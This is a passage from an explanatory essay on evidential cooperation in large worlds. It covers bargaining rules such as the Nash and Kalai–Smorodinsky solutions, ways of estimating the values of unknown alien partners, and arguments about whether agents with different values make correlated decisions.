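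Variance normalization rescales each party's utilities to have the same variance across the possible outcomes. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defend it as the method that most plausibly gives everyone an "equal say". Stuart Armstrong, who worked with them to find a principled normalization, writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed". An AI with an equal say can still lose by joining a compromise. In a counterexample of Treutlein's, player 1 can give up 1 unit of utility to benefit player 2 by 3, but the action player 2 would take for her own sake is already her best one for player 1. Their utilities have the same variance, so the normalized sum favors the sacrifice, and player 1 loses 1 unit and gets nothing in return.

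Gustafsson raises another objection in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. Using variance normalization to weigh moral theories can lead people who are unsure which theory is right to make a series of choices that is worse, according to every one of those theories, than the opposite series. MacAskill and his coauthors regard comparing theories and comparing people as formally analogous, so an AI that renormalized at each decision might leave all its partners worse off.

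Oesterheld prefers weights that give every participant the same expected gain, which is the value it expects with the compromise minus the value it expects without it. This still requires comparing the participants' units, but a mistake does less harm. In the cake example, dividing the gains equally gives each player about 1.6 extra units. If player 2's numbers were doubled by mistake, her true gain would fall to about 0.8, but all three players would still be better off than with no exchange.

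Equal gains are hard to define because they are measured against what would happen without the compromise, which could mean that nobody cooperates or that only this participant stays out. Agents with very common values may gain little by joining, since others already promote those values, so Oesterheld suggests making each value system's gains proportional to the resources it contributes.

There may also be no suitable weights. In the cake example, unless the weights produce a tie, each flavor goes entirely to one player and someone gets nothing. Weights of 2, 1 and 4 for the three players produce ties, but division A, division B and giving player 3 every cake then all score 24, so the players can't use the weights to decide what to send.

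### Treutlein's bargaining model

Treutlein avoids these problems by choosing an outcome directly, as if the participants were negotiating. He starts from a disagreement point, d, which is what each would get without a deal. The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the achievable outcome with the largest product of gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

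No participant ends up below the disagreement point. The choice of units doesn't matter either, because doubling one participant's numbers doubles the product for every outcome. The main rival is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution of 1975, in which everyone moves the same fraction of the way from the disagreement point to their own best possible outcome. In the cake example, the various rules give these results:

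| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Equal weights or range normalization | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Equal gains | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Nash | 4.8 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 4.8 | 5.3 | 2.3 |

Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution could be a focal point, an option that people who cannot communicate choose because it stands out. It is simple, it follows from several sets of plausible axioms, and it emerges from a standard model of bargaining in which the parties take turns making offers. He also found more than ten times as many papers about it as about its rival, though he concedes that this may be because the Nash solution came first and Nash is famous.

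That is weak evidence about aliens, and human theorists haven't settled on one answer. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) still treats both solutions as prominent, while *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) proposes making the worse-off party as well off as possible on a common scale. The second paper also describes how a third party could ensure that the two sides reach the compromise, but civilizations with no contact have no third party.

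In the full model, an AI doesn't know who its partners are. Each agent knows only its own type, meaning its values and circumstances. Following work by Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, Treutlein raises each type's gain to the power of that type's prior probability before multiplying the gains together, so common types count for more. In one of his examples, three quarters of agents have one type and a quarter have the other, and the value of resources grows with their square root. Every agent then spends about 85% of its resources on the common type's goals. An AI of the rarer type spends most of its resources on the other type's goals, but expects to be about 55% better off, compared with 23% for the common type.

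To show that such an outcome could be rational, Treutlein uses dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent does the best it can while treating the others' behavior as fixed, so if value adds up across regions, every agent serves its own goals. In a dependency equilibrium, the agents share a belief about how their actions are correlated, and each action they might take is at least as good as any alternative, given what it indicates about the others' actions.

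Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for everyone as the ordinary equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. This includes the Nash bargaining solution when the ordinary equilibrium is the disagreement point, but also many other compromises. The proof shows that an AI could coherently believe that its partners will choose the Nash solution if it does, but gives the AI no reason to hold that belief.

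### When a group does better by leaving

Some participants might prefer a smaller deal. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players would get 3 units each by themselves, but players 1 and 2 could get 5 each by cooperating. The Nash solution for all three gives players 1 and 2 only 4.33 each, while player 3 gets 5.67 despite doing nothing for them. Players 1 and 2 would do better to cooperate only with each other, and an AI in their position that stays in the larger compromise gives up 0.67 units for player 3's benefit.

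Treutlein proves that if value adds up across regions, there is always at least one outcome where no group could make all its members better off by leaving. Treutlein assumes that those left behind may respond with whichever efficient deals among themselves are worst for the group that left, but may not carry out pure threats. In the example, players 1 and 2 get 5 units each in one such outcome, and player 3 gets 3.

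But a stable outcome need not benefit everyone. In another example, players 1 and 2 would each get 5 units by pursuing their separate goals, and player 3 would get 15, mostly as a side effect of their actions. If players 1 and 2 cooperate, they get 8 each and player 3 falls to 5. No available outcome gives players 1 and 2 at least 8 each while keeping player 3 at 15. An AI in player 3's position would have been better off if nobody had thought of ECL.

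### When partners use different rules

The formal models mostly assume that everyone adopts the same compromise. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) examines how programs that can read each other's source code might limit the losses when bargainers prefer different efficient outcomes and fail to coordinate, but agents practicing ECL cannot read each other's code. Treutlein lists the cost of choosing different bargaining solutions as an open question.

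In the cake example, the loss depends on how much the players' rules differ. If player 2 follows the Nash solution and player 3 follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, or the reverse, everyone still gains. But player 3 loses if she follows the Nash solution while player 2 follows equal weights. Player 3 sends away two thirds of her strawberry cake, but player 2 sends all her vanilla cake to player 1, so player 3 is left with a third of a cake even though all the players meant to cooperate.

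An agent can also mistake which rule it is following. Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (2018), calls this "superrationalizing". In his example, agents with popular goals adopt a crude rule of doing whatever benefits many value systems, and assume that everyone else's rule will be equally crude. But the rule attracts them because their goals are popular. Agents with unusual goals lack that reason and may choose a different rule that favors their own kind, in which case the first agents don't get the help they expected. Gloor adds that some value systems could predictably lose even if everyone took only actions that score positively on the compromise, because agents might neglect the rare opportunities to help goals that are hard to serve.

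### Keeping a deal after bad news

Another of Oesterheld's examples shows how an agent can lose even when everyone agrees on the weights and follows them perfectly. Agent 1 likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite taste. Tomorrow each will control a distant machine that makes only one flavor, but they don't yet know which. Each can then press one of two buttons, sending either one cake to itself or 1.2 cakes to the other agent. Their reasoning is perfectly correlated. Their positions are symmetric today, so they agree to maximize the unweighted sum of their utilities.

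The next day they learn that the machine makes vanilla. A cake is now worth 1 unit to agent 1 and 2 units to agent 2. Under the agreement, agent 1 should send 1.2 cakes to agent 2, because that adds 2.4 units to the total instead of 1. Agent 2 should keep her own cake, because it is worth 2 units to her, and sending agent 1 1.2 cakes would add only 1.2 units. Agent 2 ends up with 2.2 cakes and agent 1 with none.

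If they chose new weights now, they could count agent 1's utility double. Each would then send 1.2 cakes to the other, and both would be 20% better off than if they had kept their own. The last column of the table shows what each policy was worth to either agent beforehand, if the two flavors were equally likely.

| | Agent 1, after vanilla | Agent 2, after vanilla | Either agent, beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
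| Each keeps their own cake | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| New weights on day two | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Original agreement | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

The original agreement was the best policy before the agents knew the flavor, so an updateless agent 1 keeps to it. She presses the button knowing that she will get nothing, although she could have had a cake by never cooperating.

Oesterheld doubts that an agent in a multiverse would often receive such decisive news. To learn that a compromise was bad for its values overall, the agent would need reliable knowledge of the decisions that cooperators face everywhere, and a loss in one universe may come with gains in others. He therefore expects the weights to shift little after an agent has taken a few basic facts into account. Treutlein adds that even an updateless agent should join only if the deal looks favorable on its prior beliefs. An AI could still join on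 good terms and then learn that its values are in a bad position. It can lose from the deal in this way, or because its partners chose different weights, even when every premise of ECL is true.

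## How the values of unknown partners would be estimated

The bargaining models all start from a list of players and what each one wants. An AI that tried to follow a compromise with distant civilizations would have to work out who its partners are, what they want and how common each set of goals is, without observing any of those civilizations.

### Who counts as a partner

An AI gains only by helping fellow cooperators, so it needs to know what they value. Their values may differ from those of aliens in general. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of replies to common objections, describes the cooperators as some subset of the evolved civilizations and artificial superintelligences in the multiverse, but doesn't specify which.

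Even among cooperators, one agent's choice may be evidence about another's without the reverse being true. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* tentatively recommends that Alice help Charlie. If each of them helps the one whose choice is evidence about their own, Alice's decision to help Charlie is evidence that Bob will help Alice.

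Finnveden sorts the possible partners into humans, evolved aliens and misaligned AIs. Finnveden counts an AI as misaligned if its values are very different from what the species that first created it intended, so an AI that faithfully serves a species with bizarre tastes doesn't qualify.

Oesterheld sets five conditions that an agent's values must meet before cooperation with it can work.

| Condition | An agent that fails it |
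|---|---|
| It cares about the state of the world, and not only about its own acts or states of mind | Someone who wants never to lie, but doesn't mind if others do |
| It cares about regions where other cooperators may live | An egoist |
| Others can work out its values in enough detail | A species whose tastes no outsider could guess |
| Others have the power to serve those values | A species that cares only about its own members, who cannot exist elsewhere |
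| Everyone gains if all cooperate | A ruler who wants only paperclips, paired with one who wants only staples |

The first condition excludes fewer agents than it might seem to. In a survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 23.6% called themselves consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and 44.1% favored theories based on duty or character. But people who refuse to kill usually also want others to commit fewer murders, and an outsider can help prevent them.

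The second condition concerns an agent's values rather than its knowledge. Someone who has never heard of other universes can still benefit from what happens in them if their values also apply there.

Oesterheld illustrates the fourth condition with the Namuhs, a species that has advanced decision theory and cares only about Namuhs. Their bodies need different laws of physics, and they don't care about simulated Namuhs, so nobody in another universe can do anything for them. He also imagines a civilization of brilliant mathematicians who value only new and interesting theorems. An outsider could prove theorems for them, but the mathematicians have probably already found any theorem the outsider could prove.

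The fifth condition fails when partners want different things from the same material and neither is better at producing what the other wants. If the paperclip ruler and the staple ruler have a hundred tons of steel each, a ruler who gives up a ton loses exactly as much as the other gains. If their factories become more efficient with scale, cooperation can leave both worse off. Suppose output grows with the square of the steel used. Each ruler gets 10,000 units of its own product by keeping all its steel, but only 5,000 if both split their steel evenly between paperclips and staples.

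### Which of a partner's wishes matter

An AI needs to know only the values that would guide its partners' choices and that concern distant things, which Oesterheld calls "far values". How the partners want their friends to behave is irrelevant, because the AI will never be one of those friends.

A harder problem is whether the AI should serve its partners' actual wishes or the ones they would have if they were better informed. If a thirsty woman asks to drink from a glass that she doesn't know is poisoned, most people would refuse her, because she would not want the drink if she knew. Adjusting preferences in this way is called idealization. It is fairly safe when it only corrects a factual mistake, but Oesterheld warns that it is less safe when it relies on moral arguments, because people may settle on whichever position they hear defended first. One experiment found such order effects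 even in philosophers. If the order of arguments does matter, there may be no single answer to what someone would want after reflection. In principle, the AI should idealize its partners' values only in ways they would accept, but it would also have to find out which ways those are.

Idealizing partners' values can also lead to self-deception. Oesterheld admits that he is tempted to think environmentalists would support intervening in nature, or even destroying habitats, if they understood how much wild animals suffer. He then imagines environmentalists deciding that he would love nature if he spent more time in it, and spreading wilderness to other planets on his behalf. An AI that idealized this freely might conclude that everyone, on reflection, wants what it wants. It would then devote no resources to others' values while believing it was cooperating, and it would have reason to expect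 agents who reason as it does to treat its values the same way.

### Starting from human values

The first way to estimate alien values is to study human values, since humanity is the only civilization available to study. For example, the moral foundations theory of psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Haidt and his colleagues found that social conservatives tend to draw on all five, while liberals rely mainly on care and fairness.

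Oesterheld thinks loyalty, authority and sanctity matter less to a compromise between civilizations, because people usually attach them to a particular group. A person who reveres one nation's founders gains nothing when aliens revere their own. Care and fairness are easier to promote from a distance, although people disagree about whether unequal wealth or its redistribution is unfair.

Almost nobody has studied how people care about alien civilizations, so Oesterheld relies on the construal level theory of the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. According to the theory, people think concretely about things close to them and abstractly about things distant in space, time, social connection or likelihood. If these kinds of distance have similar effects, what people want for strangers or future generations is evidence of what they would want for aliens. The theory might also apply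 to other species, because any species that builds a civilization probably has to plan ahead and think about things it cannot see.

Paul Bain and colleagues (2013) asked people to imagine society in 2050 after some change, such as legal marijuana, looser abortion laws, success against climate change, or many more atheists or Muslims. Participants predicted how caring, moral and competent people would be, what values they would hold, how much crime and poverty there would be, and how far the economy and technology would have developed. Only the prediction that a change would make people more caring and moral was reliably associated with support for that change today. Expected crime, poverty and economic growth mattered in only a few cases or not at all.

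If aliens were similar to the study's participants, an AI might serve them better by creating kind societies than rich ones. But Oesterheld treats the study's result as an illustration, not a guide to action. The participants may have seen kindness as a sign of happiness, which the researchers did not ask about. Cultures also disagree about what counts as moral behavior, and results in social psychology often fail to replicate.

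Because only cooperators matter, Oesterheld also looked for values that go with accepting acausal reasoning. He used Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers to check which other views correlated with taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The strongest correlation he reports, 0.15, is with philosophers describing their own work as Wittgensteinian. The next, 0.139, is with rejecting the view that the mind is purely physical. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in answers, and knowing that a philosopher holds either view reveals little about what they would want for a distant galaxy.

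In LessWrong's 2012 and 2013 member surveys, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by about ten to one. Members were also overwhelmingly liberal and unusually concerned about animals, but these traits may reflect who joined the forum more than who accepts acausal reasoning. Oesterheld compares early supporters of ECL to computer users in 1970, who were very different from the general public that later took up computers.

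The main problem with using surveys to estimate what civilizations value is that everyone researchers can question belongs to one species on one planet, with a shared evolutionary history and cultures that have influenced one another. Even a very large survey therefore has a sample size close to one for this purpose.

### Reasoning from how values arise

The second way is to study the processes that produce values and work out what they would produce elsewhere. Oesterheld assumes that nearly all agents either evolved or, like AIs, descend from agents that did. Evolution often selects for cooperation between individuals who can return favors, so he is fairly confident that many aliens care about satisfying the preferences of some others. Cultural evolution then affects which of them adopt superrationality. He suggests that superrationality would appeal most to those who are curious about philosophy,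 who think of goals as utility functions, or who depend more on cooperation because their values are unpopular at home.

Explanations like these are easy to invent, and they can make a trait that humans happen to have seem inevitable. Biologists call such accounts "just-so stories". For example, in Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Altruism* (2020), an interview about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, the writer Keith Cooper complains that people often assume older civilizations will be altruistic, as if evolution led there, and that they tend to confuse altruism with being nice. His interviewer finds the assumption anthropocentric, since nobody knows anything about life beyond Earth.

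Oesterheld's remedy is to combine the two methods by taking a human value as a hypothesis and asking whether evolution and culture would systematically favor it. This can filter out values that humans hold by accident, such as reverence for a particular book, but he acknowledges that cooperators would need another way to find values that no human has thought of.

An AI would also need to give more weight to agents that control more resources. Civilizations that destroy themselves early, or that choose not to colonize space, should count for less than their share of all civilizations. Minds copied from biological brains into computers might count for more, because they could multiply and run much faster than the originals. Oesterheld expects such minds to be more willing to accept non-causal decision theories.

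AIs with unintended goals are the largest unknown. Oesterheld expects many long-lasting civilizations to build superintelligent AI, and thinks its values may differ from its creators' because it is hard to program an AI to pursue the right goals. Nobody knows how often this happens. If such AIs controlled 90% of cooperators' resources, even a perfect account of what evolved species want would cover the values behind only the other 10%. The AIs' goals might also be harder to predict, because an AI can in principle have almost any goal, while evolution restricts what living things want.

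### What a superintelligence could add

Chi and Aldred think it is nearly impossible for humans today to work out the values of a particular alien civilization, but they expect much better guesses later. Meeting some aliens and extrapolating from them could improve those guesses. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* cites estimates that an expanding humanity, or its AIs, would eventually encounter alien AIs. Chi and Aldred also suggest studying which values tend to emerge from evolution or from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI system during training.

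A superintelligence could also simulate how civilizations develop. Bostrom, in *AI creation and the cosmic host*, presumes that very advanced civilizations could run vast numbers of simulations of human-like histories. An AI could vary the planet and the species, then record what the surviving civilizations valued and which of them accepted ECL. With 1,000 independent histories, it could usually estimate the share of civilizations with a given value to within about three percentage points. It would probably miss a value that occurs in one in a million civilizations. More histories would reduce sampling error, but they would not correct a mistake in the starting assumptions, such as simulating only planets like Earth.

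In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Jim doubts that simulation would be worthwhile, because whether two agents' decisions are linked could depend on trivial details, such as someone's mood or who first told them about an idea. To find the agents linked to one particular person, a simulation would have to track all these details, which might take more resources than trade would gain. This objection is strongest if an agent's partners are an unusual group. If they are typical of cooperators in general, which DiGiovanni gives reason to doubt, the AI needs only overall statistics. The AI would also need to do the research only once, and could then use the results to allocate whole galaxies.

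An AI that found out exactly what its partners do would lose its evidential reason to cooperate, like the player who hears the postal worker's forecast. Studying general patterns is safer than studying particular partners, but *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* leaves open when an agent that isn't updateless should stop learning about other civilizations.

Running simulations could also affect what the AI believes about itself. Oesterheld describes Paul Almond's argument that an evidential agent's decision to simulate civilizations is evidence that others do the same, and therefore that the agent is itself in a simulation. An AI that would dislike being in a simulation therefore has a reason not to run any. Oesterheld notes that the effect may be negligible if simulated civilizations would greatly outnumber real ones whatever the AI decides.

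### When a near miss is worthless

An AI's help may be worth nothing to a civilization even if its estimate of that civilization's values is nearly right. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of boredom. An AI that understood almost everything humans value, but not their dislike of repetition, might fill the universe with one perfect experience, repeated forever. Yudkowsky thinks a future that did not inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. If alien values are equally fragile, an AI could use a galaxy's resources to pursue a civilization's goals and produce something its members would consider a waste.

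Under Oesterheld's rule for perfectly correlated agents, the less likely gifts are to suit their recipients, the more valuable they must be when they do. Suppose every cooperator's gift has a probability p of suiting its recipient and is otherwise worthless. A gift worth b_other when it succeeds is then worth p × b_other on average, so giving is better only if b_other exceeds b_u/p. In the earlier example of a star system that could yield 10 units for the AI or 11 for a random cooperator, the AI should now give only if p is above 91%. If one gift in ten succeeds, a successful gift must be worth more than ten times what the giver gives up.

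Oesterheld accepts that values are fragile but thinks Yudkowsky exaggerates how fragile they are. He argues that a universe of repetitive happiness may be dull but is much better than one full of suffering, so a flawed attempt to help can still do a lot of good. He adds that this judgment may reflect his own values, which are mostly about welfare and strongly prioritize preventing suffering.

His better argument is that an AI practicing ECL only has to benefit some cooperators, not any particular civilization. Yudkowsky was concerned with giving an AI the values of one species, where a near miss is a failure. Whether the ECL task is easier depends on how values are distributed. If they fill a continuous region, an action that fails to benefit one civilization will probably benefit another, but if they form small clusters with empty space between them, a near miss benefits nobody.

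Oesterheld expects values on any one planet to cluster. Many people follow the morality of the Bible and many follow that of the Quran, but few follow a mixture. In a large enough multiverse, the same ideas would have combined in other ways, so he thinks civilizations elsewhere would fill many of the gaps between clusters. But this doesn't show that they would fill all the gaps equally, and some combinations of values may be so rare that serving them is a poor use of a galaxy's resources.

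An AI also has to consider how well others will guess its own values. Chi and Aldred suggest that agents can judge the average cooperator's competence by extrapolating from their own, so an AI that struggles to work out its partners' values should expect many of them to struggle with its values too. Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that many agents will know about simple value systems such as utilitarianism, while few will know about parochial ones. An AI with a complicated and unusual goal could therefore help others successfully but receive very little that it wants in return.

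### The objection from ignorance

Many people have told Oesterheld that an agent should pursue its own goals, since nobody knows what distant agents want. Jim defended a version of this view in 2023, but no longer agrees with all of it. Jim argued that people should assume ECL makes no practical difference unless they find solid evidence about their partners' values. There are many more ways to promote something irrelevant than to promote the right thing, so someone who acts on a poor guess is more likely to be a "sucker" than to gain from trade.

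Oesterheld replies that an agent doesn't know how common its own values are either. Under the compromise, it should give less weight to goals that may be rare, including its own. If an AI sees a 10% chance that a fifth of cooperators hold some value, and otherwise expects none to hold it, that value has an expected share of 2%. The AI's own goal might have a larger or smaller share. Oesterheld concedes that someone who grew up on a planet where everybody agreed could reasonably give little weight to any other specific value system. On Earth, though, people can see that their values are only some of many.

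This reply rebuts the claim that ignorance automatically favors one's own goals, but it leaves out how well an AI can serve each goal. An AI may be equally unsure how common its own goal and an alien goal are, yet it knows how to serve its own. Oesterheld says elsewhere that agents are worse at benefiting values they don't understand. The AI should therefore discount an attempt to benefit strangers for the chance that it fails, as well as for the chance that few cooperators want that benefit.

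An agent's choices may also have unknown effects on very strange agents, effects that could outweigh everything it can foresee. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accepts that this is a problem but argues that it isn't specific to ECL. If the world is large and choices have this kind of influence, an agent has such effects whether or not it tries to cooperate.

### Serving what many share

Oesterheld recommends two ways to act without knowing what partners value. One is to do things that will be useful whatever they value, such as learning more about them. The other is to favor "universalist" values, meaning those that a large share of cooperators hold. Aliens will rarely care about the United States, for example, but many may care about justice or welfare. The agent doesn't have to identify particular partners and can serve many at once, as with the consensium in Forethought's example.

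He sees several limits to this approach. An agent may care about shared goals only once its private ones are satisfied. Another may have none of the shared goals, and would lose from a compromise that moved resources toward them. Agents can also use the same word for different values, as the disagreement over fairness shows.

Gloor mentions a different strategy of cooperating mostly with the value systems one knows best. If civilizations with completely alien values follow the same rule, each will help the neighbors it understands. Finnveden likewise starts with the values of people on Earth, because somebody certainly holds them. This reduces the risk of serving a goal nobody has. It also gives well-known values an advantage, so an AI with an obscure goal should expect few others to help it under this rule.

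Value systems may agree more about what to avoid than about what to pursue. Oesterheld thinks nearly all of them reject premature death, war and suffering, even though they disagree about what a good future would contain. Finnveden makes a similar suggestion about people who think a good future must get many complex, specifically human details right, while suffering alone is enough to make a future bad. If these people are right, many more aliens may share their dislike of suffering than their picture of a good future.

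For each value, Finnveden measures an agent's influence by multiplying the number of actors who share the value, weighted by their power, by the agent's average correlation with them. Suppose ten times as many actors share someone's view of suffering as share their view of a good future, but the first group correlates with that person only half as strongly on average. The value of reducing suffering, relative to creating that future, is then multiplied by 10 × 1/2, or five.

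The figures of ten and one half are only examples, and Finnveden says this is the implication of ECL he has thought about least. Misaligned AIs that care only about something like paperclips would not change the ratio, because they share neither concern. But if they control most of the cooperators' resources, reducing suffering would serve only a small part of the compromise, even if every evolved species wanted it.

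## Whether agents with different values make correlated choices

Under ECL, even an AI that knows exactly what distant civilizations want has reason to help them only if its choice is evidence about the choices of agents whose goals differ from its own. If its choice is evidence only about agents who share its goals, giving resources away suggests that those agents are doing the same, but not that anyone is giving anything in return.

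An AI can have reason to cooperate even if its choice influences agents with different values less than it influences agents who share its values. In Chi and Aldred's example of a million agents, where a gift is worth three times what the giver gives up, the AI should give as long as its influence on each agent with different values is more than about a third of its influence on each agent with the same values. If the fraction were a tenth, a gift would have to be worth a little over nine times what the giver gives up. The figure is not quite ten because 1% of each gift goes to agents who share the AI's values.

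### What makes two choices correlated

Oesterheld suspects that no simple rule determines how the decisions of different agents correlate, although people judge such links every day. In his example, Anna hurts her right arm and bandages it with her left hand. When Bob later hurts his left arm, an onlooker expects him to bandage that arm rather than copy Anna by bandaging his right. The onlooker understands that Anna was trying to stop the bleeding and applies the same reason to Bob's situation.

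Two agents' choices can correspond even if one builds museums and the other relieves suffering, provided they act for the same reason. But an agent's choice gives it no evidence about agents who don't know or care about the reason behind it. Oesterheld imagines a donation game against nineteen people who all make fun of superrationality. A player who cooperates on superrational grounds gets no evidence that any of them will cooperate. Likewise, an AI persuaded by ECL can count only on agents who might be persuaded by something like the same argument.

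A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* notes that when an AI starts to reason about ECL, this may break its correlation with an agent that is otherwise identical but hasn't started to do so. The AI therefore needs grounds for thinking that the correlation would hold when both agents take it into account. The commenter suspects that finding such grounds would be much like the mutual modeling involved in acausal trade, in which case ECL would lose some of its advantage of requiring little computation.

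### The case for correlation across values

Oesterheld's main argument is that how an agent reasons is separate from what it wants. Some critics object that an agent correlates only with very close copies of itself. He replies that decision theories such as EDT are compatible with a very large set of possible minds, with all kinds of values and ways of assigning conditional probabilities. The range of values supports his argument, but two followers of EDT who assign conditional probabilities differently may reach opposite conclusions about whether to cooperate, so a shared decision theory isn't enough to make their choices match.

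Finnveden's more direct argument is that the case for ECL is almost the same whatever the reader wants. Replacing "art" with "happiness" changes none of its steps, so whatever leads one reader to accept it should lead others to accept it too. There is a little evidence for this. Finnveden reports that, among people who care about the long-run future, those who mainly want to bring about very good outcomes and those who mainly want to prevent suffering have thought about ECL in similar ways. But they are all human and draw on the same small literature, so their agreement is little evidence of how an alien with strange goals would respond.

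Oesterheld also argues that the correlations can be very weak and still matter. Suppose 99.99% of agents are not correlated with the AI, and the other 0.01% are a billion agents. If the AI's cooperation makes each of those billion one percentage point more likely to cooperate, the AI can expect 10 million more cooperators.

An AI with a small, independent chance of influencing each of very many agents almost certainly influences some of them, so it isn't betting on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Oesterheld compares this to a box of a million balls, each of which has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. Any particular ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains between 900 and 1,100 blue balls. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* adds that the box would be a gamble if the balls were either all blue or all not blue. An AI would likewise be gambling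 if it probably influenced nobody but had a small chance of influencing everyone. The FAQ considers it unlikely that anyone would view their influence this way unless they were already very confident in CDT.

A large number of agents can generally make up for weak correlation between their choices and the AI's, but it may not do so when their values differ from the AI's. If agents reason alike only when they share goals, the AI's choices aren't correlated with those of any agent with different goals, and adding more of these agents doesn't help. A larger population also increases the AI's total influence on agents who share its goals, so the comparison between the two groups stays the same.

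### Whether the correlation could be negative

A negative correlation would be worse for the AI than no correlation, because its cooperation would then be evidence that others defect. Oesterheld doubts that negative correlations are common. Suppose someone thinks 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered ECL cooperate, and then learns that one randomly chosen agent among them does. They would naturally raise their estimate slightly, whereas negative correlation would require lowering it. A few eccentric agents might reason as the AI does and then do the opposite, but Oesterheld sees no reason for evolution to produce many of them.

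An agent might try to become negatively correlated with others, so that its own defection would be evidence that everyone else cooperates. It would apparently have to find out what the others do and then do the opposite, which would commit it to cooperating whenever they defect. It couldn't adopt such a rule and then defect regardless. Oesterheld compares this to committing to write down the 100th digit of π and then writing 6, in the hope of making the digit a 6. An agent with no correlation to others would do just as well by defecting without modifying itself. If an agent were positively correlated with others, its self-modification would be evidence that they were modifying themselves in the same way, and so that many more agents were defecting.

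There is also a mathematical limit. Let each agent's choice be 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects. The covariance of two choices is positive if they tend to match and negative if they tend to differ. For n agents:

1. The variance of the total number of cooperators equals the sum of the n individual variances plus the n(n − 1) covariances, counting each pair once in each direction. A variance cannot be negative, so this sum is at least zero.
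2. A quantity that is always 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the individual variances add up to at most n/4.
3. The covariances must therefore add up to at least −n/4. Dividing by n(n − 1) gives a minimum average covariance of −1/(4(n − 1)).

With a million agents, the average agent's covariances with all the others can total between −1/4 and almost 250,000. If all the agents are equally likely to cooperate, then at worst an average agent's cooperation is evidence for one fewer cooperator among the others. Oesterheld therefore suggests that it is prudent to assume that positive correlations dominate, since an agent has very little influence if they don't. He adds that the details of this argument, and whether it works at all, depend on how likely the various patterns of covariance are.

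The limit applies to the average over all pairs, while ECL depends on pairs with different values. Suppose half of the million agents want paperclips and half want staples. Agents within each half always choose alike, and the two halves always choose differently. Each agent's covariances then total 499,999 × 1/4 − 500,000 × 1/4, or −1/4, which is the lowest total the limit allows. Cooperating would be disastrous for either half, because the other half would defect. The mathematics doesn't rule this out, so Oesterheld has to rely on it being implausible that agents would invert one another's reasoning. This is fairly convincing, because it is hard to see why wanting staples would lead an agent to do the opposite of what paperclip maximizers do. A more realistic worry is that the correlation between agents with different values is close to zero.

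### The case against correlation across values

Jim accepts that people should practice ECL in theory, but argued in 2023 that decisions are much harder to link than its supporters assume. Two agents' decisions are linked, on this account, only if the agents meet three conditions:

- They have compatible decision theories.
- They process information similarly enough to reach the same beliefs about whether they are linked.
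- They have encountered sufficiently similar evidence.

Details as trivial as a person's mood can affect these conditions, so even two versions of the same woman, whom Jim calls Alice, might not be linked if they heard about ECL on different days. A being from another planet would match her on all three conditions only by an extraordinary coincidence.

Jim compares this to evolution. When two animals look and behave exactly alike, they usually share an ancestor, and convergence from separate origins is much rarer. Similarly, most agents whose decisions are linked to Alice's would be linked because they have a lot in common with her, probably including her values. An agent with other values would have to have come to decide the same way through some narrow and unusual path. Its values would then be unrepresentative of what cooperators in general want, and Alice would have no practical way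 to work out what those values were.

Fragile links weaken the case for ECL less than they first seem to. If moods and chance encounters weaken Alice's link to aliens, they also weaken her link to people who share her values, and her decision depends on the relative strength of the two. For simplicity, Jim also treats any two agents as either linked or not, but ECL needs only a slight change in probability, which can remain even if nobody could predict what Alice will do on a given day. Jim concedes that gains from trade could be large even if hardly any of the linked agents have different values, as long as there are enough agents overall.

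The comparison with ancestry is the stronger part of the argument. A shared origin tends to produce both similar reasoning and similar goals, so agents who reason alike should share goals more often than chance. This lowers an AI's influence on agents with other values relative to its influence on agents that share its values, although the comparison doesn't show by how much.

Jim now thinks DiGiovanni makes the same case better. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL can guide the actions of humans or early AIs, and probably of advanced superintelligences too. In DiGiovanni's model of decision-making, agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. DiGiovanni has since written that this skepticism "basically holds up". The claim about superintelligences matters because an obvious reply to Jim is that an AI would be less moody than Alice. If agents'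 values affect their correlations because of how decisions work in general, more careful reasoning would not remove the effect.

DiGiovanni also questions the assumption that an agent should regard itself as an algorithm and not only as a particular physical system. This assumption makes correlation between agents with different values seem easy, because an AI that accepts it may feel that it is choosing for every agent that runs the same algorithm, with each agent's goals as just one of the inputs. If the AI instead thinks of itself as one particular machine, it needs evidence that some other machine would choose as it does. ECL can survive this criticism if it rests on EDT, which requires only such evidence, but the AI still has to find it.

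Finnveden also argues that an AI's choice is weaker evidence about what other agents will do if the AI has already seen many agents choose. Suppose an AI has watched a thousand varied systems consider ECL, and a third of them accepted it. If the AI now accepts it too, its estimate of the chance that the next such system accepts should rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Its choice may still be strong evidence about agents that are especially similar to it, since it has seen fewer of those, and shared values may be an important similarity. General knowledge about how agents respond to ECL would then reduce how much the AI's choice affects its expectations about agents with different values more than about agents that share its values.

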